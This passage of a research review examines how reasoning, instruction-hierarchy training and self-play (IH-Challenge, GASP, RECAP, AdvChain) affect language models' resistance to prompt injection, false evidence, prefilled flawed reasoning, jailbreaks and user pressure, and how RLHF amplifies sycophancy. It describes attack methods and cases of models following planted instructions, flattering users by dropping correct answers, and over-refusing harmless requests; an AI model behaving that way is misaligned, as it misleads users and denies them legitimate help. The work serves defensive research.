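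*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training set of conflicts between instructions, is the development closest to manipulated context. It was used in reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini which role's instructions take priority. A short program checked each answer, and an attacking model generated new conflicts throughout training. Average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. GPT-5-Mini was already a reasoning model but still had considerable room for improvement, and training on instruction priority achieved much of that improvement. Attacks through outside material remain harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into a chat,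 but a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

### Decisions without written reasoning

If reasoning protects models, those that skip it should be easy to mislead. Several companies now sell models that choose from a list of options in a fraction of a second and report a probability for the choice, without writing anything first. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Yue Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four of them: Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14 from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, and Microsoft Decision-1.

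They built 1,440 tasks in which a model had to click the right button on a web page. The tasks covered six kinds of calculation, such as comparing two numbers or working out a percentage, at eight levels of difficulty. Each page contained the original figures, a comment from an outside party and two to four buttons. The attacker could change only the comment, and used it in one of two ways. On a page that gives A as 2 and B as 3 and asks whether A is greater than B, they were:

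- **False conclusion:** the comment says that someone has verified that A > B is true.
- **False evidence:** the comment says that A denotes −2 and B denotes −3.

On clean pages, the four models chose correctly 91.0% of the time on average. With a poisoned comment, at least one of the two attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer on 81.2% of all tasks, including those the model got wrong without an attack. Separately, false conclusions succeeded on about 50% of tasks and false evidence on about 58%.

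Jev 1.13's reported probabilities gave little warning of its errors. With false conclusions on the page, it was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence of 83%. Accepting only decisions with at least 95% confidence would leave 2 errors among 1,091 decisions on clean pages, but 464 errors among 484 decisions on pages with false conclusions.

Yue Li and colleagues then compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general chat model that shares its base model and can reason before it answers. They used 48 of the tasks, each with both attacks, for a total of 96 poisoned pages. They ran the test once with a plain prompt and once with a cautious one that told the model to weigh outside information against the original figures.

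| Model and setting | Poisoned pages correct, plain prompt | Poisoned pages correct, cautious prompt | Mean reasoning tokens, cautious prompt | Mean response time, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 29.17% | 38.54% | not reported | 0.29 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | 54.17% | 68.75% | 0 | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 83.33% | 95.83% | 28 | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium effort | 91.67% | 97.92% | 36 | 1.96 s |
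| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 92.71% | 98.96% | 39 | 1.87 s |

The paper's headline comparison is between Luna Decisions, which scores 38.54%, and GPT-6 Luna at low effort, which scores 95.83% with fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna scores 68.75% with reasoning switched off, so about 30 points of the 57-point gap come from other differences between the two systems and 27 from reasoning. With the plain prompt, other differences account for 25 points and reasoning for 29. Reasoning therefore accounts for roughly half of the headline gap. It also accounts for less than half of the extra delay, since GPT-6 Luna takes 1.19 seconds even when it doesn't reason.

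Half of the gap is still a large effect. With the cautious prompt, low-effort reasoning gave 26 more correct answers on the 96 poisoned pages. Attack success, which counts only the attacker's chosen answer, fell from 19.8% to 4.2%. Reasoning also raised accuracy on clean pages from 87.5% to 100%, so part of the gain on poisoned pages probably comes from better arithmetic. This is expected under the argument that accuracy and resistance come from the same ability.

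The comparison is limited as evidence about training because GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off is the same trained model, answering without reasoning first. It shows how reasoning affects a model that has learned to reason, but not whether that model is easier or harder to mislead than one that never learned to.

### Why false evidence works best on easy tasks

The fast models were most vulnerable to false evidence on the easiest tasks and to false conclusions on the hardest. Among tasks that Jev 1.13 had answered correctly on the clean page, false evidence led to a confident error on 66% at the easiest level and 11% at the hardest. False conclusions did so on 26% at the easiest level and 65% at the hardest.

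Yue Li and colleagues explain this by how much calculation each attack leaves to the model. False evidence changes the premises, but the model still has to calculate the answer. If the task is easy, a model that accepts the premises will calculate correctly and reach the answer the attacker wanted. If the task is hard, it may make a mistake and reach a different answer. A false conclusion requires no calculation. On an easy task the model can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but on a hard one it can't work out the answer in a single pass, and the comment provides one.

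This supports part of Liu and colleagues' argument, since a model's ability helps the attacker when the model accepts a false premise. But these fast models write no chain of thought, so this kind of failure can happen without written reasoning. For GPT-6 Luna, a short chain of thought made this failure less common. With the plain prompt, false evidence succeeded 31% of the time with reasoning off, 21% at low effort and 10% at high effort.

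False conclusions lost even more of their effect, falling from 40% to 13% and then 4%. They went from being the stronger attack with reasoning off to the weaker one with reasoning on. The numbers are small (10% is 5 tasks out of 48), but the change makes sense because working through a problem exposes a wrong answer more readily than a wrong premise. The true figures were also still on the page, so the model could check the false premise against them, which it could not do with a false definition of spam.

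Telling fast models to be careful reduced the success of false conclusions for all four models, but increased that of false evidence for all but Luna Decisions. For Jev 1.13, the success rate of false evidence rose from 61% to 67%. An instruction to ignore all outside information worked far better, cutting that model's average attack success rate from 62% to 10%. However, an agent can't follow that instruction if its task is to summarise a forum discussion, because it has to use what other people wrote.

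### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Reasoning might protect models by helping them recognise attacks, or by helping them work out the right answer whether or not they recognise the attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) provides some evidence against the first explanation. In its test, models only had to say whether a prompt was an attack, and every model had a lower F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, with thinking on than with it off. The test allowed only brief reasoning, so longer reasoning might have done better.

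*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studies agents that encounter a planted instruction during a task. It measures how much of the variation in the outcome is settled by the time the agent has read the instruction. Switching thinking on lowered that share by 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.46), so part of the decision moved into the reasoning. But the agent discussed the instruction early on in most of the runs in which it complied, compared with nearly half of those in which it resisted, so an agent can evidently notice a planted instruction, think about it and still follow it.

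Small tests that compare a model with thinking on and off can also be misleading. In *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026), planted instructions worked on one model in 5 of 12 cases without thinking and 1 of 11 with it. In a follow-up, they worked in 2 of 12 cases without thinking and 3 of 12 with it, reversing the direction of the difference.

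### Reasoning models under repeated pressure

Users can also mislead a model by challenging it repeatedly over a conversation. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Yubo Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise, a claim that most people disagree, and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer.

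The main score gives the first answer a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by a constant γ for each later round. Because γ is below one half, a wrong answer in one round lowers the score by more than correct answers in all later rounds can raise it. Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the only model in the comparison without reasoning training. The effects were modest, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations.

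The differences between reasoning models were much larger. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer at some point on 30 of the 621 questions it had first answered correctly, or about 5%. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy but changed its answer on 347 of 664, or 52%, and was the only one that did not beat GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 40% and beat GPT-4o only narrowly. All of these models reason, so something else in their training must explain much of the difference. Yubo Li and colleagues suspect particular training objectives or alignment strategies, but did not test this.

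Every model was vulnerable to the suggestion of a specific wrong answer, which was the most or second most successful of the eight challenges against each one. Appeals to expertise were the least effective overall, because a bare claim of authority doesn't give the model an alternative answer to adopt and justify. Grok-4.1 was especially prone to accepting suggested answers, which accounted for 44 of its 101 recorded failures.

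This study supports the case less firmly than experiments that vary reasoning within one model, because GPT-4o is older and differs from the other nine models in more than reasoning. The test also rewards stubbornness, since the challenges followed only correct answers and a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. Yubo Li and colleagues found that the models' confidence in their answers clustered around 93% to 95% and had almost no relation to whether the answers were right, with a correlation of 0.07. They suggest that the process of reasoning makes models more confident. If so, some of the firmness that helped these models keep their correct answers could also make them hold on to wrong ones when a user offers a valid correction.

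## The case that it depends on what the training rewards

A third group of researchers holds that a model's robustness to misleading text depends on whether some of its training prompts contained such text, and whether training rewarded the model more for not being misled. In their view, neither reasoning training nor preference training in itself makes a model easier or harder to mislead. They would therefore expect reasoning models to differ widely, as they do, in how often they give up correct answers under repeated challenges.

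In RLVR, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Suppose a share m of the training prompts contains a misleading passage, and compare two models that each solve a share c of the problems when nothing interferes. One always relies on its context, so it fails whenever the passage is present and earns c(1 − m) on average. The other checks its context and earns c. The difference is cm, which is zero if every prompt is clean. Training only on clean prompts therefore favours neither checking the context nor relying on it. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on whether the reward favours agreement.

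### Corrupted steps in a mathematical solution

In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), Shuozhe Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took school mathematics problems that a model had solved in all four attempts and cut off one of its correct solutions partway. GPT-5 then wrote a fluent continuation that contained an error, and the model had to carry on from there. Accuracy was only 12% to 15%.

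Their remedy, called GASP, makes one model play both attacker and solver:

1. Take a problem the model reliably solves and keep the first part of a correct solution.
2. Prompt the same model to rewrite roughly the next tenth of the solution so that it misleads.
3. Have the model continue from the rewritten passage, with no warning to look for errors. The solver earns 1 if the final answer is right, and the attacker earns 1 if it is wrong.
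4. Update the model in both roles, so that the attacks get harder as the solver improves.

The reward in step 3 is too rare to teach much at first. The training algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a recovery rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Shuozhe Li and colleagues therefore show the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and have it write a short repair. They then train it to produce that repair when it sees only the corrupted passage.

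| Model | Clean problems: before / after GASP | Corrupted solutions: before / self-play without repairs / GASP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7% / 70.3% | 12.4% / 34.4% / 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9% / 72.4% | 14.3% / 36.7% / 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% / 82.9% | 13.8% / 40.5% / 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% / 93.7% | 14.7% / 44.4% / 98.7% |

These results compare GASP with the starting models, not with models given the same amount of extra training on clean problems. The table contains something close to that comparison, because DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further RLVR on mathematics. The two models differ by 9 points on clean problems but by only 2 on corrupted solutions, about what one would expect if ordinary RLVR does not affect whether models check for errors.

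A model could also have learned to ignore whatever passage came last, since in training that passage was always meant to mislead. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Qwen3-8B's score also rose from 18% to 95% on a test that required finding the first wrong step in a given solution and explaining the mistake. GASP also raised the same model's accuracy on lightly reworded common-sense questions from 22% to 96%. The 22% seems oddly low, because the edits were mild and the model reliably answered the original questions.

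When GPT-5 wrote the repairs instead, accuracy on corrupted solutions reached only 53% to 67%. Those repairs were often correct but worded in ways the model would rarely have produced. Training on them also changed the model's internal representations more and lowered its accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Training that starts from flawed reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety. Some services let a user write the beginning of a model's chain of thought, which the model then continues. This is called prefilling. The researchers took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from them on 313 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37% on average.

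Good openings influenced the models just as much. When the smallest model continued from the safest model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%. In mathematics, an opening from the largest model raised the smallest model's accuracy from 78% to 91%, while an opening from the smallest model lowered the largest model's accuracy from 90% to 83%. The models seem to have learned to continue whatever reasoning they are given, good or bad.

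Their method, RECAP, dates from October 2025 and works as follows:

1. Collect flawed openings. For a harmful request, a poorly aligned model starts to reason towards helping. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, an overcautious model starts to reason towards refusing.
2. Put up to 500 words of this reasoning at the start of the trained model's own chain of thought, for half of the safety prompts. The remaining prompts, including all the mathematics, have no such opening.
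3. Let the model finish its reasoning and answer, 16 times per prompt.
4. Reward only the final answer, for being safe, helpful or mathematically correct. A model that follows a flawed opening to its natural end earns little.
5. Adjust only the probabilities of the words the model wrote itself, so that it never practises producing the flawed opening.

The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues also trained copies of the same models on the same prompts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but without flawed openings. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

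| Test (higher is better) | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same requests after a flawed opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

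Ordinary reinforcement learning made this model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. RECAP made it safer still without that problem, so the over-refusal was a side effect of the ordinary method and not a strict trade-off. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not have the problem under either method, scoring 96.8 on harmless requests with both, but RECAP raised its safety score after flawed openings from 80.5 to 98.1. Neither model became less accurate in mathematics than its original version, although other kinds of safety training have made reasoning models less accurate.

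One variation tests the third position almost directly. Peng and colleagues replaced the flawed openings with safe ones on the same harmful requests, and the resulting model was less safe than one trained with no openings. They suggest that a model given a safe opening can earn the reward just by following it. Both versions used reinforcement learning on supplied reasoning, but only the version with flawed openings rewarded the model for resisting that reasoning.

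How RECAP protects a model is less clear. RECAP-trained models reconsider their reasoning in 74% of their chains of thought on WildJailbreak, compared with 44% after ordinary training. But when an attacker replaced the entire chain of thought and left the model to write only its answer, the RECAP version of the Llama model still responded safely to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. Reconsidering cannot explain that result, because the model wrote none of the chain of thought. The training must also have changed how the model uses finished reasoning when it answers.

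RECAP did not include flawed openings in mathematics, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work. GASP complements RECAP because it trains on flawed mathematics but not on harmful requests.

### Examples of mistakes and their correction

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, approach the same weakness through imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They argue that ordinary safety training shows a model only flawless reasoning, so the model never learns how to respond to its own mistakes, which leads to what they call a snowball effect. They looked at harmful requests where a model's reasoning began safely but its answer was harmful. GPT-4o rated the harm of each reasoning step on a five-point scale, and the ratings rose from below 1.5 to above 4. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers chose cases that started safe and ended badly, so the evidence for the effect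 is in how the harm built up over many steps.

Zhu and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples in which a teacher model had inserted a mistake and its correction into sound reasoning. In 800 of them, the mistake is starting to justify a harmful request, and the correction identifies the danger and abandons the justification. In the other 200, the mistake is starting to refuse a harmless request, and the correction identifies the caution as misplaced. They report that models trained this way resist jailbreaks and tampered reasoning better and refuse fewer harmless requests, with no loss of reasoning ability. These models did about as well as models trained on 15 times as much data.

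AdvChain trains the model to write the whole example, including the mistake, whereas RECAP leaves the inserted mistake out of the update. This difference might matter because under AdvChain the model practises making the mistake as well as recovering from it.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Planted instructions call for a different reward, because a model can't tell from an instruction's content alone whether to obey it. A request to end a reply with a pancake recipe is fine from a user but suspicious in a web page. Instruction-hierarchy training, such as IH-Challenge, ranks instructions by source, with the system first, then the developer, the user and tool outputs. It rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

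OpenAI reports that training on IH-Challenge raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 when a user contradicted the system's rules, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when a user contradicted the developer. The score for conflicts between the system and the developer stayed at 0.86. Scores on GPQA's science questions did not change, and those on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 0.93 to 0.94. The score on one test of over-refusal improved from 0.79 to 1.00, while the score on another fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

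OpenAI lists these last four scores under the heading "No capability regressions", but two others in the same list fell by more. The share of chats in which the model's answer beat o1's fell from 71% to 66%, and a preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Neither drop is large, but they suggest that rewarding a model for ranking its sources can make its answers slightly less appealing. Mixing in some preference training might reverse the loss, in which case the loss would be another side effect.

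OpenAI's later models continue this approach and score highly in its safety tests. Bao Yilong's *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an account of safety tests dated October 7. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which come through outside material. The smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%, respectively.

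TechRepublic gives failure rates for the previous generation from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, while its successor's failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%. If the tests are comparable, the failure rate fell by about four-fifths for direct attacks but only about a quarter for indirect ones. Luna may have become worse at resisting indirect attacks, as its failure rate rose from 2.94% to 4.20%.

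These are percentages of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use. An attacker with 24 independent tries, each with a 2.87% chance of success, would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### When extra reasoning pays off

The benefit of reasoning may also depend on what the training contained. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning drove the success rate of many text attacks towards zero, but it did much less against altered images. Attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% at the highest level of reasoning. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. According to RICH, extra computation when answering protects a model more the closer the attack's elements are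 to what it saw in training. A model has to make sense of an altered input before it can reason about its instructions for handling it.

The researchers tested three related vision-language models, one with no adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images), one with light and one with heavy adversarial training. In one test, the attacker tries to make the model call the shape of a football in a picture a cube. The attacker uses access to the model's internals to adjust the pixels step by step, making that answer more likely, within a limit on how far each pixel can change. The prompt includes an instruction to trust an accompanying text, which describes the ball as round. They added computation crudely, by repeating that text up to five times, and counted the steps the attacker needed.

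| Adversarial training | Small pixel changes: no text → five repeats | Large pixel changes: no text → five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-v1.5) | 5.7 → 7.0 steps | 6.2 → 7.4 steps |
| Light (FARE-LLaVA-v1.5) | 18.8 → 27.2 steps | 6.7 → 9.2 steps |
| Heavy (Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5) | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 steps |

Repetition widened the gap between the models under large pixel changes. McDonald and colleagues write that equal gains for all three models, or larger gains for the weaker ones, would have counted against the hypothesis. So would gains limited to the heavily trained model, but the lightly trained model also benefited under small pixel changes, which are closer to the images it was trained on. The averages cover only 12 combinations of picture and question, and the margins of error for the lightly trained model are wide.

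The evidence from real chains of thought is more mixed. On 200 altered photographs, writing a chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the model with no adversarial training and by 9.5 points for the one with light adversarial training. Only the second gain was statistically significant by the researchers' threshold, but the two gains differ by only six photographs. The result is clearer for InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning improved its resistance significantly only after the researchers had retrained the part that processes images.

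Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. Without a chain of thought, the two adversarially trained models identified about 62% of them, compared with 69.5% for the other model. McDonald and colleagues accept that such training can harm ordinary performance and recommend it mainly for security applications. The only attacks they tested were altered images, so the hypothesis is a conjecture for false rules and planted instructions in text. If it holds for text, reasoning should help little against a false definition of spam unless the model was trained on something similar.

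### Manipulations nobody foresaw

A critic could accept all of these results and still object that such training covers only the manipulations its designers thought of. RICH is largely consistent with this objection, since it ties protection to how closely an attack resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues' results also support it, since SecAlign's training against planted instructions left a model vulnerable to false rules about spam.

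One reply is that developers can automate the work of anticipating attacks. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by self-play to find prompt injections, and uses its attacks to train other models. According to The Hacker News (2026), an early version discovered a new class of direct attack that uses a fake chain of thought. The attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports both sides, because a released model had little defence against a new kind of attack, but later training removed most of the weakness once OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI also used GPT-Red in the tests of GPT-6 Sol, according to Bao, so the 99.99% figure partly measures resistance to the sort of attacker the model had trained against, and people using other methods may do better.

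A second reply is that learning to recover from one kind of manipulation helps with others. Peng and colleagues tried three jailbreak methods that their training had not included, one of which disguises a request as a programming task. The RECAP-trained Llama model still gave unsafe answers 12% to 21% of the time, compared with 29% to 48% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Flawed openings like those in its training, but written by a different model, succeeded only 1% of the time. The protection therefore extended to unfamiliar attacks but was weaker against them. All three methods try to obtain harmful content, which is quite different from inserting a false fact or definition.

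Ranking sources may not be enough to handle false rules, because a definition of spam inside an email looks like information rather than an instruction. Developers could train models to resist such rules by adding them to emails with known correct labels and rewarding those labels. None of the work described here has tried this, but GASP's results suggest that it could work where the correct answer is known.

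Too much of this training could make a model distrust everything it reads. When Peng and colleagues put flawed openings on every safety prompt instead of half, the model became less safe and less helpful, apparently because it no longer learned to begin well on its own. Bao reports that OpenAI has noticed its newer models sometimes mistake an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. *Seirênes* (2026), a later self-play method, guards against part of this risk by training on each problem both with and without a misleading hint. Its attacker is rewarded for how much the hint lowers the solver's success, so it gains nothing from problems the solver would have failed anyway.

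Clean problems and misleading hints are still not enough to teach good judgement, because a model could get full reward on both by ignoring every hint. The training would also have to include true hints, corrections and rules that the model needs in order to answer, so that it loses as much reward by ignoring the context as by believing all of it.

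## Does training on human preferences make models defer to their context?

Preference training rewards whatever raters like, and people often like agreement, so it could teach an assistant to accept a user's mistakes. The first measurements suggested that it was only part of the cause. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts in which users describe their background and opinions, then ask the model to choose between two stances on politics, philosophy or language research. According to Yao and colleagues, large models in that study already agreed with the user before any RLHF, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. Other early results on base models were mixed. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) also found agreement in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after instruction tuning. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) put Perez's questions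 about language research to OpenAI's base models and found little or no agreement, but later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label features of the answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preference comparisons, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, even after controlling for truthfulness. People and reward models also often preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a mistake to one that corrected it. The data therefore favour agreement to some extent, but the effect on the trained model depends on how much optimisation strengthens or weakens this mild preference.

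### How optimisation amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia treat RLHF as a reweighting of answers that the model could already give. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) the reward for that answer. If training finds the exact optimum, the result is a tilted policy:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight called β earlier, so a larger β here means stronger optimisation.

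Now take a prompt that contains a user's false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The covariance theorem gives the exact change in how often the model agrees:

P_β(A = 1) − P₀(A = 1) = Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's own answers. In words, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β·r) than correcting ones. If β is small, the change is approximately

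β · p · (1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

where p is the starting rate of agreement. This gives the mean-gap condition: under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones, and falls if they earn less.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, β is 2, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0.5:

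| | Agree | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight, e^(2 × reward) | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Probability × weight | 1.48 | 2.17 |
| Probability after training | 40% | 60% |

Agreement doubles, but it falls to about 8% if the rewards are swapped. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means raters prefer the agreeing answer in only 62% of comparisons, so a fairly mild preference is enough to double the rate of agreement.

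The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the user before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would have raised this to 2.7%, because a model that almost always corrects the user produces very few agreeing answers for the optimisation to amplify.

Under strong optimisation, the difference in mean reward can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall, because a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. In another invented case, one agreeing answer in ten earns 3 and the rest earn nothing, for an average of 0.3, while every correction still earns 0.5. Agreement starts at 20% and falls slightly with β at 0.1, but rises to 79% with β at 2, although correction has the higher average reward.

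Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also trace the reward gap to the raters. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, the gap has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A few comparisons in which the correction wins overwhelmingly can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement, so this average can differ from the majority preference. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the bias may be worst when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake in the prompt.

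### How often rewards favour agreement

The theorem does not show how often real rewards favour agreement. To measure this, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken belief or challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the rewards favoured correction on most prompts.

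In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This test selects among answers without changing the model, so it is only indirect evidence about training. However, a model trained with full RLHF also agreed more often than the corresponding SFT model.

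Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = (1/β) · ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

or zero if this is negative. In the worked example λ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 20%. Of all policies that don't increase agreement, the penalty produces the one closest, by KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF.

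This proof applies to an ideal optimiser. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not train a model with their penalty, so its effect on general ability is untested. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. To use the penalty, a developer would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. If it works as intended, though, the amplification of sycophancy is a side effect of ordinary RLHF and not a strict trade-off.

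### What raters and judges prefer

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked whether raters prefer agreement when it is inappropriate. A rater who chooses an answer that confirms a true claim is rewarding accuracy, but counting agreement alone would misclassify that choice as a preference for flattery. The researchers used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer validated them. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human judgments on about 92% of test items.

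They examined HH-RLHF, whose raters were crowdworkers, along with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating:

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
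|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. Raters' preference for validation was weak overall and often strongest where validation was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that validated mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that did not. These differences suggest that human approval has no fixed effect on sycophancy, and that the effect depends heavily on the choice of raters, questions and instructions. Even a dataset in which most of the validation is deserved could teach a model simply that agreement is rewarded.

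Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models that grade answers against written criteria, and this grading can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps using criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions trained on criteria that suppressed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

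### Models before and after preference training

Yang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by measuring sycophancy in three open models before and after preference training. They used three tests. The rebuttal test applies the four rebuttals described earlier to mathematical and medical questions and measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. The opinion test uses Perez's prompts, and a score of 50% means that the model sides with and against the user equally often. The social test uses requests for personal advice and measures whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

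| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals: Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions: Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
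| Social: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social: Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change was about 0.3 points. Most of the agreement with opinions and nearly all of the social sycophancy were present by the end of SFT. In Olmo 3, agreement with opinions rose most during RLVR, after preference training.

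Human approval may still have had an earlier influence, because much of the SFT data came from commercial models that had been through preference training, and small models that imitate those answers could learn the same tendencies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. They also scored the training data against an internal direction associated with sycophancy in each model. In all three families, preferred answers scored higher on average than rejected ones, so the preference pairs did push towards sycophancy. But SFT supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the highest-scoring datasets were all from SFT.

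### A rise that human approval did not cause

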